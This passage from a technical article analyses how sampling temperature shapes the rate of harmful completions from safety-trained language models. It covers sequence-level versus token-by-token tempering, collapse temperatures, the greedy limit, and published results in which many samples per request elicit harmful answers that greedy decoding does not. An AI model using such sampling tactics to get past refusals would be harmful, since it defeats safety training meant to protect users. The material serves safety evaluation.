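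Interest revived when Karan and Du showed how to sample approximately from the sequence-level distribution without any training. They call it the power distribution and write α for the exponent. Their algorithm builds the text in blocks and revises it repeatedly as it goes:

1. Pick a random position in the text so far and regenerate everything from there on.
2. Compute the ratio of the new version's P(y)^α to the old version's, and correct for how likely the regeneration step was to turn each version into the other.
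3. Accept the new version if this corrected ratio is at least 1. Otherwise accept it with a probability equal to the ratio, and keep the old version if it is rejected.

The constant C appears in both the numerator and denominator of the ratio and cancels, so the algorithm doesn't need to compute it. However, the algorithm needs many extra generations per answer. *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026) avoids the repeated revisions by estimating how likely the possible continuations of each candidate token are and adjusting the low-temperature probabilities accordingly.

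In *Power-SMC*, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) generate several candidates at once with token-by-token temperature, then use the product of the normalisers as a correction weight. They prove that T = 1/α is the best choice among all rules that use only the preceding tokens, in the sense that the correction at each step does not depend on which token the model draws. Candidates that went through more uncertain steps still get lower weights.

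Their experiments show that the distinction matters for real models. The table gives the share of math problems in the MATH500 set that two open models solved with α = 4, and therefore T = 0.25 for the token-by-token comparison.

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| T = 1 | 49.8% | 49.6% |
| Token-by-token, T = 0.25 | 62.8% | 69.0% |
| Sequence-level, Karan and Du's algorithm | 70.6% | 74.8% |
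| Sequence-level, Power-SMC | 71.5% | 76.1% |

For Qwen2.5-7B, Karan and Du's algorithm took 28 times as long as ordinary sampling, and Power-SMC took 1.6 times as long. Both algorithms are approximate, so the gaps in accuracy only approximately measure the difference between the two distributions. They also concern correctness rather than harmfulness. Tomihari and Sato show that sharpening whole completions improves results only to the extent that better answers are more probable under the model. Sharpening favours more probable answers whether or not they are harmless, and in the ten-refusal example it favours the harmful one.

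### Raising the temperature can make text less varied

At any single step, raising the temperature never lowers the entropy of the next-token distribution. With sequence-level tempering, raising the temperature also never lowers the entropy of the distribution over whole completions. The earlier proof applies because sequence-level tempering is a single softmax over all completions, with log P(y) as each completion's logit. Mattei and Loureiro give a small model in which raising the token-by-token temperature can lower the entropy of whole completions.

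Their model produces two tokens, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 with probability 0.51. If the first token is 1, the second is also 1 with probability 0.51, so it is close to a coin toss. If the first token is 0, the second is 1 with probability only 0.01, so it is nearly certain to be 0. The entropy of the whole text is the entropy of the first token plus the average entropy of the second, given the first. Calculating these in bits from their parameters gives:

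| T | Chance that the first token is 1 | Entropy of first token | Average entropy of second token | Entropy of whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.095 | 60.4% | 0.969 | 0.585 | 1.554 |
| 0.57 | 51.8% | 0.999 | 0.519 | 1.518 |
| 1 | 51.0% | 1.000 | 0.549 | 1.549 |

The total entropy of the two tokens rises from zero at very low temperatures to a local maximum near T = 0.095. Between there and T = 0.57, raising the temperature adds 0.030 bits to the entropy of the first token. But it also makes the first token more likely to be 0, and after a 0 the second token is almost fixed, so the second token's average entropy falls by 0.066 bits and the total falls. At higher temperatures, the second token becomes less certain even after a 0, and the total rises again towards its maximum of 2 bits.

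(The preprint's main text mixes up the two values of the first token when it explains this mechanism. The formula in its appendix and the caption of the accompanying figure support the direction described here. The appendix also gives the first token's probability as 0.55 instead of 0.51, but the entropy dips with either value.)

The fall is only about 2% of the total, but it is larger in other examples. In the ten-refusal example, the entropy of the whole completion falls from 3.42 bits at T = 0.25 to 3.15 bits at T = 1, because probability moves from an opening with ten possible continuations to an opening that nearly always leads to the same answer. The entropy then rises to 3.19 bits at T = 2.

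These cases are constructed, and Mattei and Loureiro leave open whether the effect matters in real language models, where high temperatures also add variety at hundreds of later steps. But their result rules out a general proof that a higher temperature makes a model's answers more varied.

### Where the analogy with physics fails

The word "temperature" comes from statistical physics, where the Boltzmann distribution gives a state with energy E a probability proportional to exp(−E/T). If each completion is a state with energy −log P(y), the Boltzmann distribution is exactly sequence-level tempering. Lowering T then concentrates probability on the most probable completion, reduces entropy, and never changes which of two completions is more probable.

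Token-by-token temperature guarantees all three rules only within a single step. *Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages* (2024) explains that the softmax has the form of a Boltzmann distribution but gives the probabilities of individual tokens conditional on the past, not the probabilities of whole states. The ten-refusal example breaks all three rules at the level of completions. Cooling moves probability away from the most probable completion, and cooling from T = 1 to T = 0.25 raises the entropy. Cooling also reverses the ranking, since the harmful answer is six times as likely as any one refusal at T = 1, but each refusal is nearly six times as likely as the harmful answer at T = 0.1.

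P_token(y) can still be written in Boltzmann form, with an energy of −log P(y) + T × (log N₁ + … + log N_L). But this energy changes with temperature, by a different amount for each completion. An argument that treats a completion's energy as fixed while the temperature falls is therefore valid for sequence-level tempering but can give the wrong answer for a deployed model.

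## Why the harmful rate can rise, fall and rise again

The harmful rate is the sum of the probabilities of every completion in the harmful set. Without truncation, each probability has at most one peak as the temperature changes. Their sum can have several peaks because some harmful completions peak at lower temperatures than others.

### Adding up single-peaked curves

For a completion y, let s(y) be the slope of log P(y; β) from earlier, which is positive if the completion becomes less likely as the temperature rises. The slope of the log of the harmful rate is the average of these slopes over the harmful set, weighting each completion by its probability:

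d log r / dβ = E_H[s(y)]

Differentiating again gives

d² log r / dβ² = Var_H[s(y)] − E_H[Σₜ Var_β(zₜ)]

The last term averages the downward bends of the individual completions, and on its own it would allow only one peak. Var_H[s(y)] measures how much the slopes differ within the harmful set, and it bends the curve upwards. It is zero if the set has only one completion or if all its completions respond to temperature in the same way. If some harmful completions gain probability quickly while others lose it quickly, the variance can outweigh the last term, and the rate can dip between two peaks.

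### A rise followed by a collapse

Take the compliant opening with a logit gap of 9.21 again. This time 100 more tokens follow it, and the answer counts as harmful only if all of them are coherent. At each of these steps, one coherent token has the highest logit, and 50,000 tail tokens, which would derail the text, each lie 20 logits below it. At the opening step, only the refusing and compliant tokens compete. The harmful rate is then

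r(T) = 1/(1 + exp(9.21/T)) × [1/(1 + 50,000 × exp(−20/T))]¹⁰⁰

| T | Compliant opening | Next 100 tokens all coherent | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | over 99.99% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 99.0% | 9.9 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1.2 | 4.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 74.9% | 3.5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.3 | 8.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 35.5% | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1.5 | 2.2 × 10⁻³ | 0.04% | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ |

The harmful rate grows about 35,000-fold between T = 0.5 and T = 1.2, then falls by a factor of more than 300 between T = 1.3 and T = 1.5. The compliant opening becomes more likely throughout, but by T = 1.5 the model almost always draws at least one of the next 100 tokens from the tail.

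The example has only one harmful completion, but the figures would be the same for a much larger set. Suppose each step offers two equally good coherent tokens and 100,000 tail tokens, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ harmful completions. At every temperature, each has 2⁻¹⁰⁰ times the probability in the last column, so their total equals the figure in that column. The fixed 200-token continuation in the earlier example became less likely soon after T = 1 because its probability moved to other continuations. Here the other coherent continuations are harmful too, so after the opening the set loses probability only to tail tokens.

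### The collapse temperature

The temperature of the collapse follows from a short calculation. Suppose each step has m tail tokens, each with a logit gap of g. Their combined weight, relative to the coherent token, is m × exp(−g/T). While this is small, it is approximately the chance of drawing a tail token at that step. Over L steps, the expected number of tail tokens is therefore about

L × m × exp(−g/T)

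Setting this to 1 and taking logs gives the collapse temperature:

T_c = g / ln(m × L)

At the collapse temperature T_c, an answer has about a 1/e, or 37%, chance of containing no tail tokens. With g = 20 and m = 50,000, T_c is 1.30 for answers of 100 tokens, 1.13 for 1,000 tokens and 1.00 for 10,000 tokens. A model that writes coherent short answers at T = 1.1 may therefore be unable to finish a long one coherently at that temperature.

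The transition happens over a narrow temperature range. For 100 tokens, the chance of a fully coherent answer is about 84% at a temperature 10% below T_c and about 2% at 10% above it. For 10,000 tokens, the chances are about 90% and 0.2%. The drop is steeper for longer answers because their T_c is lower, which makes g/T larger, so the same percentage change in temperature changes the expected number of tail tokens by a larger factor.

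The harmful rate peaks slightly before the collapse. If the opening has a gap of d, the slope formula puts the peak where the expected number of tail tokens is about d/g. In this example, d/g is 9.21/20, or 0.46, which occurs at T = 1.23, where the harmful rate is 3.6 × 10⁻⁴. An opening with a smaller gap gains less from extra temperature, so it peaks at a lower temperature.

L in the formula is the number of coherent tokens an answer needs for the judge to label it harmful, which can be much smaller than the length of the answer. *Synthetic Consumer Insight Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) describes responses that began coherently at temperatures of about 1.6 and above, then drifted into unusual symbols and fragments of several languages. If an answer gives dangerous instructions before it drifts, a judge may still label it harmful. With the same tail, an answer that needs only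 ten coherent tokens has a collapse temperature of 1.52. A 100-token answer that remains harmful with about ten tail tokens in it also collapses near T = 1.52, because the expected number of tail tokens must reach ten rather than one.

Real models can also recover from a stray token or go on to produce more. *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference* (Du, Yang and Welleck, 2025) simulates both possibilities. The simulation has ten proper tokens, with logits scattered around 0, and 30,000 improper tokens, with logits at −10. Drawing an improper token raises the chance p of drawing another to 1 − (1 − p)^α, and drawing a proper one lowers it to p^α, though never below its starting value. With α = 2, one improper token raises a 10% error chance to 19%, and a second raises it to 34%. In the simulation, the average entropy per token grows slowly with temperature at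 first, then rises sharply as improper tokens come to dominate.

They found a similar spike in real language models. To check its cause, they measured the entropy at high temperatures while forcing the model to follow greedy decoding's output. The entropy stayed much lower, so most of the spike comes from the model continuing text that has already gone wrong, rather than from the direct effect of dividing the logits by a larger T.

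*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (La Rosa, 2026) provides evidence on how widespread the collapse is by testing 13 open-weight models on two sets of questions with checkable answers, at temperatures of 0.7, 1.0 and 1.3. Without truncation, six models lost between 17 and 38 percentage points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3. The other seven lost at most 10 points. In the six fragile models, the share of responses that hit the length limit or contained no readable answer rose by 26 to 78 points, while the share of completed wrong answers did not rise.

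An output can hit the length limit and still be coherent, so another model labelled a sample of the outputs without being given their temperatures. Among the sampled Llama-3.1-8B answers that hit the limit, it labelled all those at T = 1.3 as degenerate and all those at T = 0.7 as coherent but cut off.

Answers to the math problems in GSM8K are also shorter, with a median of 212 tokens at T = 0.7, compared with 398 for MMLU-Pro. Only two models' scores fell sharply on GSM8K, which fits the formula. With the tail in the example above, a 212-token answer would stay coherent 11% of the time at T = 1.3, and a 398-token answer 1.6% of the time. But the tasks also differ in subject and answer format, so length may not fully explain the result.

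Training also affects how far a model's score falls. Hermes-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B have the same base model but different later training, and Hermes lost 19 points on MMLU-Pro while Llama lost 38. A collapse temperature measured on one model may therefore not hold for another, even one with the same base. La Rosa measured correct answers rather than harmful ones, but a long harmful answer also has to stay coherent.

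### A second rise

A harmful rate can also start to rise again after it has fallen. Suppose the first token of an answer is A, B or C. A has the highest logit, B is 0.1 behind it and C is 5 behind it. Answers that open with A are always harmless, and answers that open with C are always harmful. An answer that opens with B is harmful only if the model picks its preferred token at each of the next ten steps, where that token leads its only rival by 1 logit. The harmful rate is

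r(T) = [exp(−0.1/T) × (1 + exp(−1/T))⁻¹⁰ + exp(−5/T)] / [1 + exp(−0.1/T) + exp(−5/T)]

| T | Harmful answers opening with B | Harmful answers opening with C | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 11.9% | under 0.01% | 11.9% |
| 0.2 | 35.3% | under 0.01% | 35.3% |
| 0.5 | 12.7% | under 0.01% | 12.7% |
| 1 | 2.1% | 0.4% | 2.4% |
| 1.2 | 1.3% | 0.8% | 2.1% |
| 2 | 0.4% | 4.0% | 4.4% |
| No upper limit | 0.03% | 33.3% | 33.4% |

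At very low temperatures, the model nearly always opens with A. B's logit is only slightly lower, so a small increase in temperature makes B a common opening. The ten preferred tokens that follow remain nearly certain, and the harmful rate rises. By T = 0.5, B opens 45% of answers, but the model then picks all ten preferred tokens only 28% of the time. The harmful rate keeps falling until about T = 1.2. By then C, which was negligible at low temperatures, has become likely enough that the increase in harmful answers opening with C outweighs the decrease in those opening with B.

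The probability of the harmful answer that opens with B peaks once, near T = 0.2, and the probability of C only rises as T increases. The dip appears when the two are added, as the curvature formula predicts. At T = 1.2, the slope in β is about +3.0 for the answer that opens with B and −4.9 for the harmful answers that open with C. The spread between these slopes adds 14.9 to the curvature, and the average logit variance subtracts only 1.5.

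Testing only at T = 1, or only at T = 0 and T = 1, would therefore miss the harmful rate at T = 0.2, which is almost 15 times higher than at T = 1. At T = 0, greedy decoding always opens with A, so the harmful rate is zero.

The example has no tail tokens, and adding them can remove the second rise. Suppose C needs ten coherent tokens after it, and every step, including the first, also has 50,000 tail tokens 20 logits below the top token. The harmful rate then falls from 2.0% at T = 1.2 to 1.2% at T = 1.5 and keeps falling, because as T rises, the text becomes incoherent before C can make up for B's decline.

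If the tail tokens are instead 40 logits below the top, the harmful rate still rises a second time but then falls again. It is 2.1% at T = 1.2, 6.3% at T = 2.5, 4.0% at T = 3 and below one in a million at T = 4. A second rise therefore requires an unlikely harmful route to become common at a temperature where the model can still write coherent text.

### Why the curve has no jumps

However many times the harmful rate rises and falls, it does so smoothly at every temperature above zero, provided that answers have a length limit and there is no truncation. The proof has three steps:

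1. With a finite vocabulary and a length limit, there are only finitely many possible completions.
2. The probability of each completion is a product of finitely many factors of the form exp(z/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T). The logits do not depend on T once the text is fixed, and the denominator is always positive. Each factor is therefore a smooth function of T for every T above zero, meaning that it can be differentiated any number of times. A finite product of smooth functions is also smooth.
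3. The harmful set does not change with temperature, so the harmful rate is a finite sum of these products. A finite sum of smooth functions is smooth too.

The curve therefore has no jumps or corners. The proof can fail with truncation, because a token may enter or leave the kept set at a particular temperature. If exact rates without truncation appear to jump, the curve must be steep between two test temperatures. Measured rates can also appear to jump because of sampling error.

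Testing at widely spaced temperatures can miss a peak in the harmful rate. In the example with 100 coherent tokens, tests at T = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 give a highest rate of 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, but the true peak between those settings is more than three times as high. The tests would also show the rate falling by a factor of about 110 from T = 1 to T = 1.5, but would miss that it rises first.

There is also a limit on how steep the curve can be. Over all completions, harmful or not, s(y) averages zero, and its variance equals the expected total of the logit variances along the text. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard bound on how strongly two quantities can vary together, then gives

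|dr/dβ| ≤ ½ × √(expected total logit variance)

If the logit variance is 2 at each of 100 steps, the right-hand side is about 7.1, so near T = 1, changing the temperature by 0.01 can change the harmful rate by at most about 7 percentage points. With 10,000 steps, the limit is ten times higher, so the rate could in principle go from almost zero to almost 100% between T = 1 and T = 1.02. The curve would still be smooth, but few tests would use temperatures close enough together to show this gradual change.

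The proof depends on the length limit, because an infinite sum of smooth functions can have a corner. Suppose a model writes only brackets, starting with one already open, and stops when every bracket is closed. At each step it can pick a closing bracket with logit 0 or one of two kinds of opening bracket, each with logit −1. Below T = 1/ln 2, or about 1.44, closing is more likely than opening, so the text is certain to end. Above that temperature, the chance that it ever ends is exp(1/T)/2, which is 82% at T = 2. If the judge counted every finished text as harmful, the harmful rate would stay at 100% up to T = 1.44 and then start to fall, with a corner at that temperature. With any length limit, however large, the corner becomes a smooth bend.

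### Claims of a phase transition near T = 1

In physics, a phase transition is a sharp change in a system's large-scale behaviour, such as a magnet losing its magnetisation when heated. Strictly, the change is sharp only in an infinitely large system, which for generated text means an infinitely long text. Several papers report that language models undergo such a transition as the sampling temperature changes.

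*Phase transition in large language models and the criticality of natural languages*, by Kai Nakaishi and two colleagues, makes the most detailed case. They generated text without truncation from Pythia 160M, a small base model, and replaced every word with its part of speech. They then measured how strongly finding a proper noun at one position correlated with finding another at a later position. At T = 0.4, the text repeated itself, so the correlation levelled off above zero as the distance between the positions grew. At T = 1.6, it fell quickly towards zero. At T = 1, it decayed as a power of the distance, as correlations in human writing do.

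Their main evidence for a real transition is the sum of the correlations over the whole text. Below about T = 1, this sum kept growing as the text got longer, whereas above that temperature it levelled off. They infer that in an infinitely long text the sum would become infinite at a critical temperature near 1. They found similar behaviour in Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters and in models trained on five other languages.

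Other papers report the change at different temperatures. In *Phase Transitions in Large Language Models and the O(N) Model*, Sun and Haghighat (2025) had Qwen2.5 models of six sizes generate 1,024 tokens from the openings of Wikipedia articles. They calculated an "energy" from the similarity between the vectors that represent the tokens, and found a transition from meaningful text to nonsense at about T = 1.2 for every size. *States of LLM-generated Texts and Phase Transitions between them* (2025) reports a transition at about T = 0.8.

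Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, used a more general method to find the temperatures at which the distribution of outputs changes fastest. They measured how easily an ideal classifier could tell outputs generated just below a temperature from those generated just above it. For Pythia 70M and one prompt, they found two such temperatures, about 0.02 and 0.5. The outputs were only ten tokens long, so the smoothness proof applies and neither temperature can be a singularity. They suggest that the upper one is better described as a crossover, a rapid but smooth change, because they also found one in a simple model that picks each word by its overall frequency and ignores the words around it.

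They also tested the physical analogy, using −log P(y) at T = 1 as the energy of a text. In their model, average energy sometimes fell as temperature rose, which can't happen in a physical system at equilibrium. They attribute this to sampling one token at a time rather than drawing whole texts from a Boltzmann distribution.

Kühn and Rosenow (2026), in *Power-Law Correlations Without Apparent Temperature-Tuned Criticality in Fixed-Tree Hierarchical Languages*, question whether power-law correlations show that a model is near a critical temperature. They built an artificial language in which each text is generated as a tree. A single symbol at the top produces two symbols, each of those produces two more, and so on for ten levels, which gives a text of 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 16. They could calculate the exact probability of every next token from the language's rules, so they could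 apply temperature token by token without training a model.

At every temperature tested, the information that the last token carried about an earlier token fell roughly as a power of the distance between them. As the temperature rose, the correlations gradually weakened and the information fell more steeply with distance. The measurements showed neither a plateau at low temperatures nor a clear change to exponential decay at high ones.

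In the tree, the path between two tokens r positions apart typically has about 2 × log₂ r links. If the information shrinks by a constant factor with each link, it shrinks as a power of r. This happens at any temperature, so a power law by itself is not evidence of a special temperature.

Their result weakens only one part of the argument for a transition. Nakaishi and colleagues also found a plateau at low temperatures, which did not appear in the artificial language. They found that total correlation grows with length, which Kühn and Rosenow did not measure. A fixed tree may be too simple to produce the repetitive loops of a real model. At high temperatures, the correlations in the artificial language soon became too weak to measure, so some power-law fits used as few as three distance levels. Kühn and Rosenow say that their result does not rule out a transition in real language models.

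A sharp change near T = 1 at a single text length fits either explanation, but testing longer texts would help distinguish them. At a true critical temperature, the change should get sharper as texts grow longer, and the temperature where it happens should settle near a fixed value. In the tail-token example, the collapse also gets sharper with length, but its temperature keeps falling, from 1.30 at 100 tokens to 1.00 at 10,000, and would approach zero for extremely long texts.

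A harmful rate measured with a length limit changes smoothly with temperature in both cases. A transition in the general statistics of text also doesn't determine where a particular harmful rate bends. In the A, B and C example, the largest changes happen below T = 1 and are unrelated to incoherent text.

### Averaging over prompts

Published harmful rates are usually averages over a set of prompts, and averaging can add bends to the curve that no single prompt's curve has. Suppose a test has 100 prompts, and the compliant opening is 0.5 logits ahead of the refusal for five of them and 5 logits behind for the other 95. In both groups, the answer is harmful only if 100 coherent tokens follow the opening, and the tail is the same as before (50,000 tokens with a gap of 20).

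| T | Harmful rate, each of the 5 | Harmful rate, each of the 95 | Average harmful rate | Prompts with a harmful answer in 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 99.3% | under 0.01% | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 0.7 | 67.1% | 0.08% | 3.4% | 12.2% |
| 1.1 | 57.4% | 0.99% | 3.8% | 64.7% |
| 1.3 | 21.1% | 0.74% | 1.8% | 54.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.02% | under 0.01% | under 0.01% | 0.3% |

For each of the five prompts on which the model already tends to comply, the harmful rate only falls as temperature increases. For each of the 95 prompts that the model nearly always refuses at low temperatures, the rate rises and then falls. The average across all 100 prompts first falls because of the five, then rises because of the 95, and finally falls again because the text becomes incoherent.

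The last column gives the expected share of prompts with at least one harmful answer in 100 draws, and it peaks at a different temperature from the average harmful rate. The average rate is higher at T = 0.1 than at T = 1.1, but the share of prompts with at least one harmful answer is 13 times higher at T = 1.1. With a single prompt, the two measures would always rise and fall together, because the chance of at least one harmful answer in n draws, 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ, increases with the harmful rate r.

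With more varied prompts, the average harmful rate could have more bends, or a steep drop could become gradual. If some harmful answers need ten coherent tokens and others need 10,000, their collapse temperatures range from 1.52 down to 1.00, given the example's tail. The average rate could then decline slowly across that range, even if the rate for each prompt drops abruptly.

Some evidence suggests that real prompts differ in this way. Arnold and colleagues found that the effect of temperature depended strongly on the prompt, although many prompts had a transition near T = 1, one far below it, or both. *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* (2025) measures how firmly a model has stored a fact, partly by the temperature at which the model loses confidence in its answer. This is useful only if that temperature differs between answers. Neither paper measured harmful answers,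 but if harmful requests vary as much, the shape of an average curve depends on which prompts the testers chose as well as on the model.

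## What happens as temperature approaches zero

Unless tokens tie for the highest score, a prompt's harmful rate approaches 100% as T approaches zero if the greedy completion is harmful, and 0% if it is not. This holds however many times the rate rises and falls at higher temperatures.

### Proof that sampling collapses onto the greedy completion

At each step t of the greedy completion, gₜ is the gap between the two highest logits, and V is the vocabulary size. Each of the V − 1 tokens below the top one has a logit at least gₜ lower, so its probability at temperature T is at most exp(−gₜ/T). The chance of drawing any of these tokens is therefore at most (V − 1) × exp(−gₜ/T).

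A sampled answer differs from the greedy completion only if it departs from it at some step. The chance of a departure anywhere is at most the sum of the chances at the individual steps, so

P(greedy completion) ≥ 1 − (V − 1) × Σₜ exp(−gₜ/T)

If no gap is zero, every term in the sum shrinks to zero with T. A length limit keeps the number of terms finite, so the greedy completion's probability approaches 1. (It need not be the model's most probable completion at T = 1.)

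As temperature approaches zero, the probability of the greedy completion approaches 100%, so a prompt's harmful rate approaches 100% if that completion is harmful and zero if it is harmless. For a set of prompts, the average harmful rate approaches the share of prompts whose greedy completion is harmful. A test that uses greedy decoding, as HarmBench does, therefore measures this limit.

Suppose the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and the greedy completion has 100, with a gap of 2 at every step. At T = 0.1, the bound guarantees the greedy completion a probability of at least 99.3%. At T = 0.2, the bound is negative, so it guarantees nothing. The bound is conservative because it treats all 31,999 other tokens as being as likely as the runner-up. If the runner-up is much more likely than the remaining tokens at each step, the greedy completion still has a probability of 99.5% at T = 0.2.

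When the greedy completion is harmless, how fast the harmful rate falls depends on G, the smallest sum of logit gaps along any harmful completion. At low temperatures, if no tokens tie for the top score, the rate is approximately A × exp(−G/T), where A is the number of harmful completions with that sum. If a compliant opening has a gap of 9.21 and only top-scoring tokens follow it, G is 9.21 and the rate is about 10⁻⁴⁰ at T = 0.1.

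### Near-ties delay the collapse

A low temperature removes a rival token only if T is well below the gap. With two competing tokens, the runner-up's probability depends only on the gap divided by T:

| Gap between the top two logits | T = 1 | T = 0.1 | T = 0.01 | T = 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26.9% | 0.005% | under 0.001% | under 0.001% |
| 0.1 | 47.5% | 26.9% | 0.005% | under 0.001% |
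| 0.01 | 49.8% | 47.5% | 26.9% | 0.005% |

With a gap of 0.01, the runner-up token still has a 27% probability at T = 0.01, a temperature most users would regard as practically zero. For the 100-token answer above, the bound guarantees a 99% chance of the greedy completion only when T is at most about one-twentieth of the smallest gap, or about 0.0005 if that gap is 0.01.

Longer answers have more chances to contain a near-tie. If one step in 1,000 has a gap below 0.01, a 500-token answer has a 39% chance of containing at least one. Most of these near-ties will not change the harmful rate, because both tokens lead to answers with the same label. A near-tie matters when one token leads to a refusal and the other to a harmful answer. In the earlier example with openings A, B and C, the greedy answer was harmless, but an opening only 0.1 behind it raised the harmful rate to 35.3% at T = 0.2.

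### Exact ties

Two tokens with exactly the same logit have equal probabilities at every temperature T above zero. If k tokens tie for the highest logit, each one's probability approaches 1/k as T approaches zero. Greedy decoding software instead uses argmax, which selects only one of the tied tokens.

When tokens tie for the highest probability, the harmful rate can approach a value between 0% and 100%. Suppose a refusal and a compliant opening tie at the first step. After the compliant opening, three tokens tie, and only one of them leads to a harmful answer. If there are no other ties, the harmful rate approaches 1/2 × 1/3, or about 16.7%. An argmax rule gives 0% or 100%, depending on which of the tied tokens it picks.

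Exact ties would be rare if computers stored logits with unlimited precision, but many models run in BF16, a 16-bit number format. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) identify this format as a major source of unstable output. BF16 stores only seven binary digits after the leading one, so neighbouring values between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. If software rounds logits of 20.03 and 20.05 to BF16, both become 20 and are exactly tied.

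### Why a greedy answer does not predict rates at higher temperatures

For most smooth curves, the height and slope at one point give at least a rough idea of the height nearby. This fails at T = 0. The slope of exp(−g/T) is

(g/T²) × exp(−g/T)

As T approaches zero, 1/T² grows, but exp(−g/T) shrinks much faster, so the slope approaches zero. With g = 1, the slope is 0.0045 at T = 0.1 and about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁰ at T = 0.01. Every higher derivative is exp(−g/T) multiplied by a polynomial in 1/T, and it also approaches zero because the exponential shrinks faster than any power of 1/T grows.

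With a length limit and no truncation, we can compute the harmful rate by adding, multiplying and dividing finitely many such terms, and the denominators do not approach zero. All the rate's derivatives therefore approach zero too. A Taylor series at T = 0, which extends a curve from its value and derivatives at that point, would give the same rate at every temperature.

Two prompts can both produce refusals under greedy decoding even though the compliant opening is 0.5 logits behind the refusal for one and 9.21 behind for the other. If every answer after that opening is harmful and no other tokens compete, the harmful rates at T = 1 are 37.8% and 0.01%. At T = 0, the harmful rate and all its derivatives with respect to temperature are zero for both prompts. A tester would need the logit gaps, or samples at a positive temperature, to tell the prompts apart.

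In real models, prompts with harmful greedy answers may also tend to have high rates of harmful completions at T = 1, but testers would have to measure whether they do. A harmless greedy answer does not by itself put any useful limit on the harmful rate at T = 1.

### One greedy answer against 10,000 samples

Angell and colleagues tested four models with safety training besides Llama-3.1-8B, using 313 requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark. An automated judge scored every answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they counted answers scoring 0.75 or more as harmful.

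| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 samples at T = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The first column gives the limit of the average harmful rate as T approaches zero, assuming no ties for the most likely token. The second gives the rate of getting at least one harmful completion over repeated attempts, so it depends on the number of attempts as well as the temperature. With perfectly repeatable greedy decoding, all 10,000 attempts at a prompt would produce the same answer, and the second rate for Llama-3.1-8B would stay at 1.6%.

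The table doesn't give the average harmful rate at T = 1, and the second column hardly constrains it. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate could be anywhere from 0.0074%, if each of the 74.0% of requests got exactly one harmful answer, to 74.0%, if every answer to those requests was harmful. The greedy rate of 1.6% lies between these extremes, so the table doesn't show whether the average rate is higher at T = 1 than near zero.

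Unless the judge was wrong, the second column shows that many requests with harmless greedy answers have a positive harmful rate at T = 1. The judge's false alarms accumulate over 10,000 samples, but they probably do not explain most of the results, because the figure for Olmo-3-7B is low. If false alarms were equally common for all five models, they could account for at most about 18 of the 74 percentage points for Llama-3.1-8B.

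The ranking of models also changes with the number of samples. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B have the same greedy figure to one decimal place, but Angell and colleagues report that, with repeated sampling, Llama gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen until about 1,000 samples per request, when the order reversed. (The paper calls the Llama model Llama-3.2-8B at this point, but no model of that name was in the experiment.)

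### Frozen text in an early experiment

In a 2024 experiment with Pythia 70M, Arnold and colleagues found transitions near T = 0.02 and T = 0.5. They described the text as "frozen" below the first, sensible but varied between the two, and random above the second.

A single near-tie between two tokens could produce the lower transition. For nearby temperatures, the paper's measure of how fast the output changes reduces to the Fisher information, a standard measure of how sensitive a distribution is to a parameter. With two competing tokens, the Fisher information for temperature is the variance of the logit divided by T⁴. It is largest when T is about a quarter of the gap between the two logits, so a gap of about 0.08 would put the peak near T = 0.02. A different prompt would have different gaps, which would change the freezing temperature.

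They also reported that, below a temperature of 0.2, average energy rose as the temperature fell. The energy of a text is −log P(y) at T = 1, so the colder samples were on average less probable under the model's T = 1 distribution.

The earlier example with ten refusals behaves the same way. Its harmful answer has an energy of 1.02 and each refusal has an energy of 2.81, so the average energy rises from 2.18 at T = 1 to 2.81 as cooling moves probability to the refusals.

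### What software does at T = 0

Software can't apply the temperature formula at T = 0 because it would have to divide by zero, so developers treat T = 0 as greedy decoding. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, does this and also turns off top-k, top-p and min-p, which would make no difference because the most probable token always survives truncation. It also rejects requests for several greedy completions at once, since they should all be identical.

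Dividing logits by a very small positive temperature can produce values too large for the computer to represent, so vLLM raises any positive temperature below a fixed floor to that floor. An older variant, documented in nm-vllm's *Source code for vllm.sampling_params*, has no such floor and switches to greedy decoding whenever T is below 0.00001. A request for T = 0.000001 can therefore lead to greedy decoding in one version and low-temperature sampling in another, and the answers may differ if two tokens nearly tie.

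### Why repeated greedy runs still differ

A deployed model may give different answers to the same prompt even with greedy decoding. Google Cloud's documentation page *Content generation parameters* describes responses at temperature 0 as "mostly deterministic", with a small amount of variation still possible.

The variation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of additions can change the result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) gives an extreme example. Adding 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracting 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost in rounding. Subtracting 10²⁰ from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. Each logit comes from many long sums, so a different order of additions can shift it slightly.

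Researchers disagree about why the order changes. Yuan and colleagues attribute it to how a GPU, the type of processor that runs most large models, schedules parallel threads. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their explanation and argues that it misses the main cause. Its engineers multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on a GPU and got identical results. They add that the calculations a language model uses to produce text don't normally include operations whose result depends on which thread finishes first.

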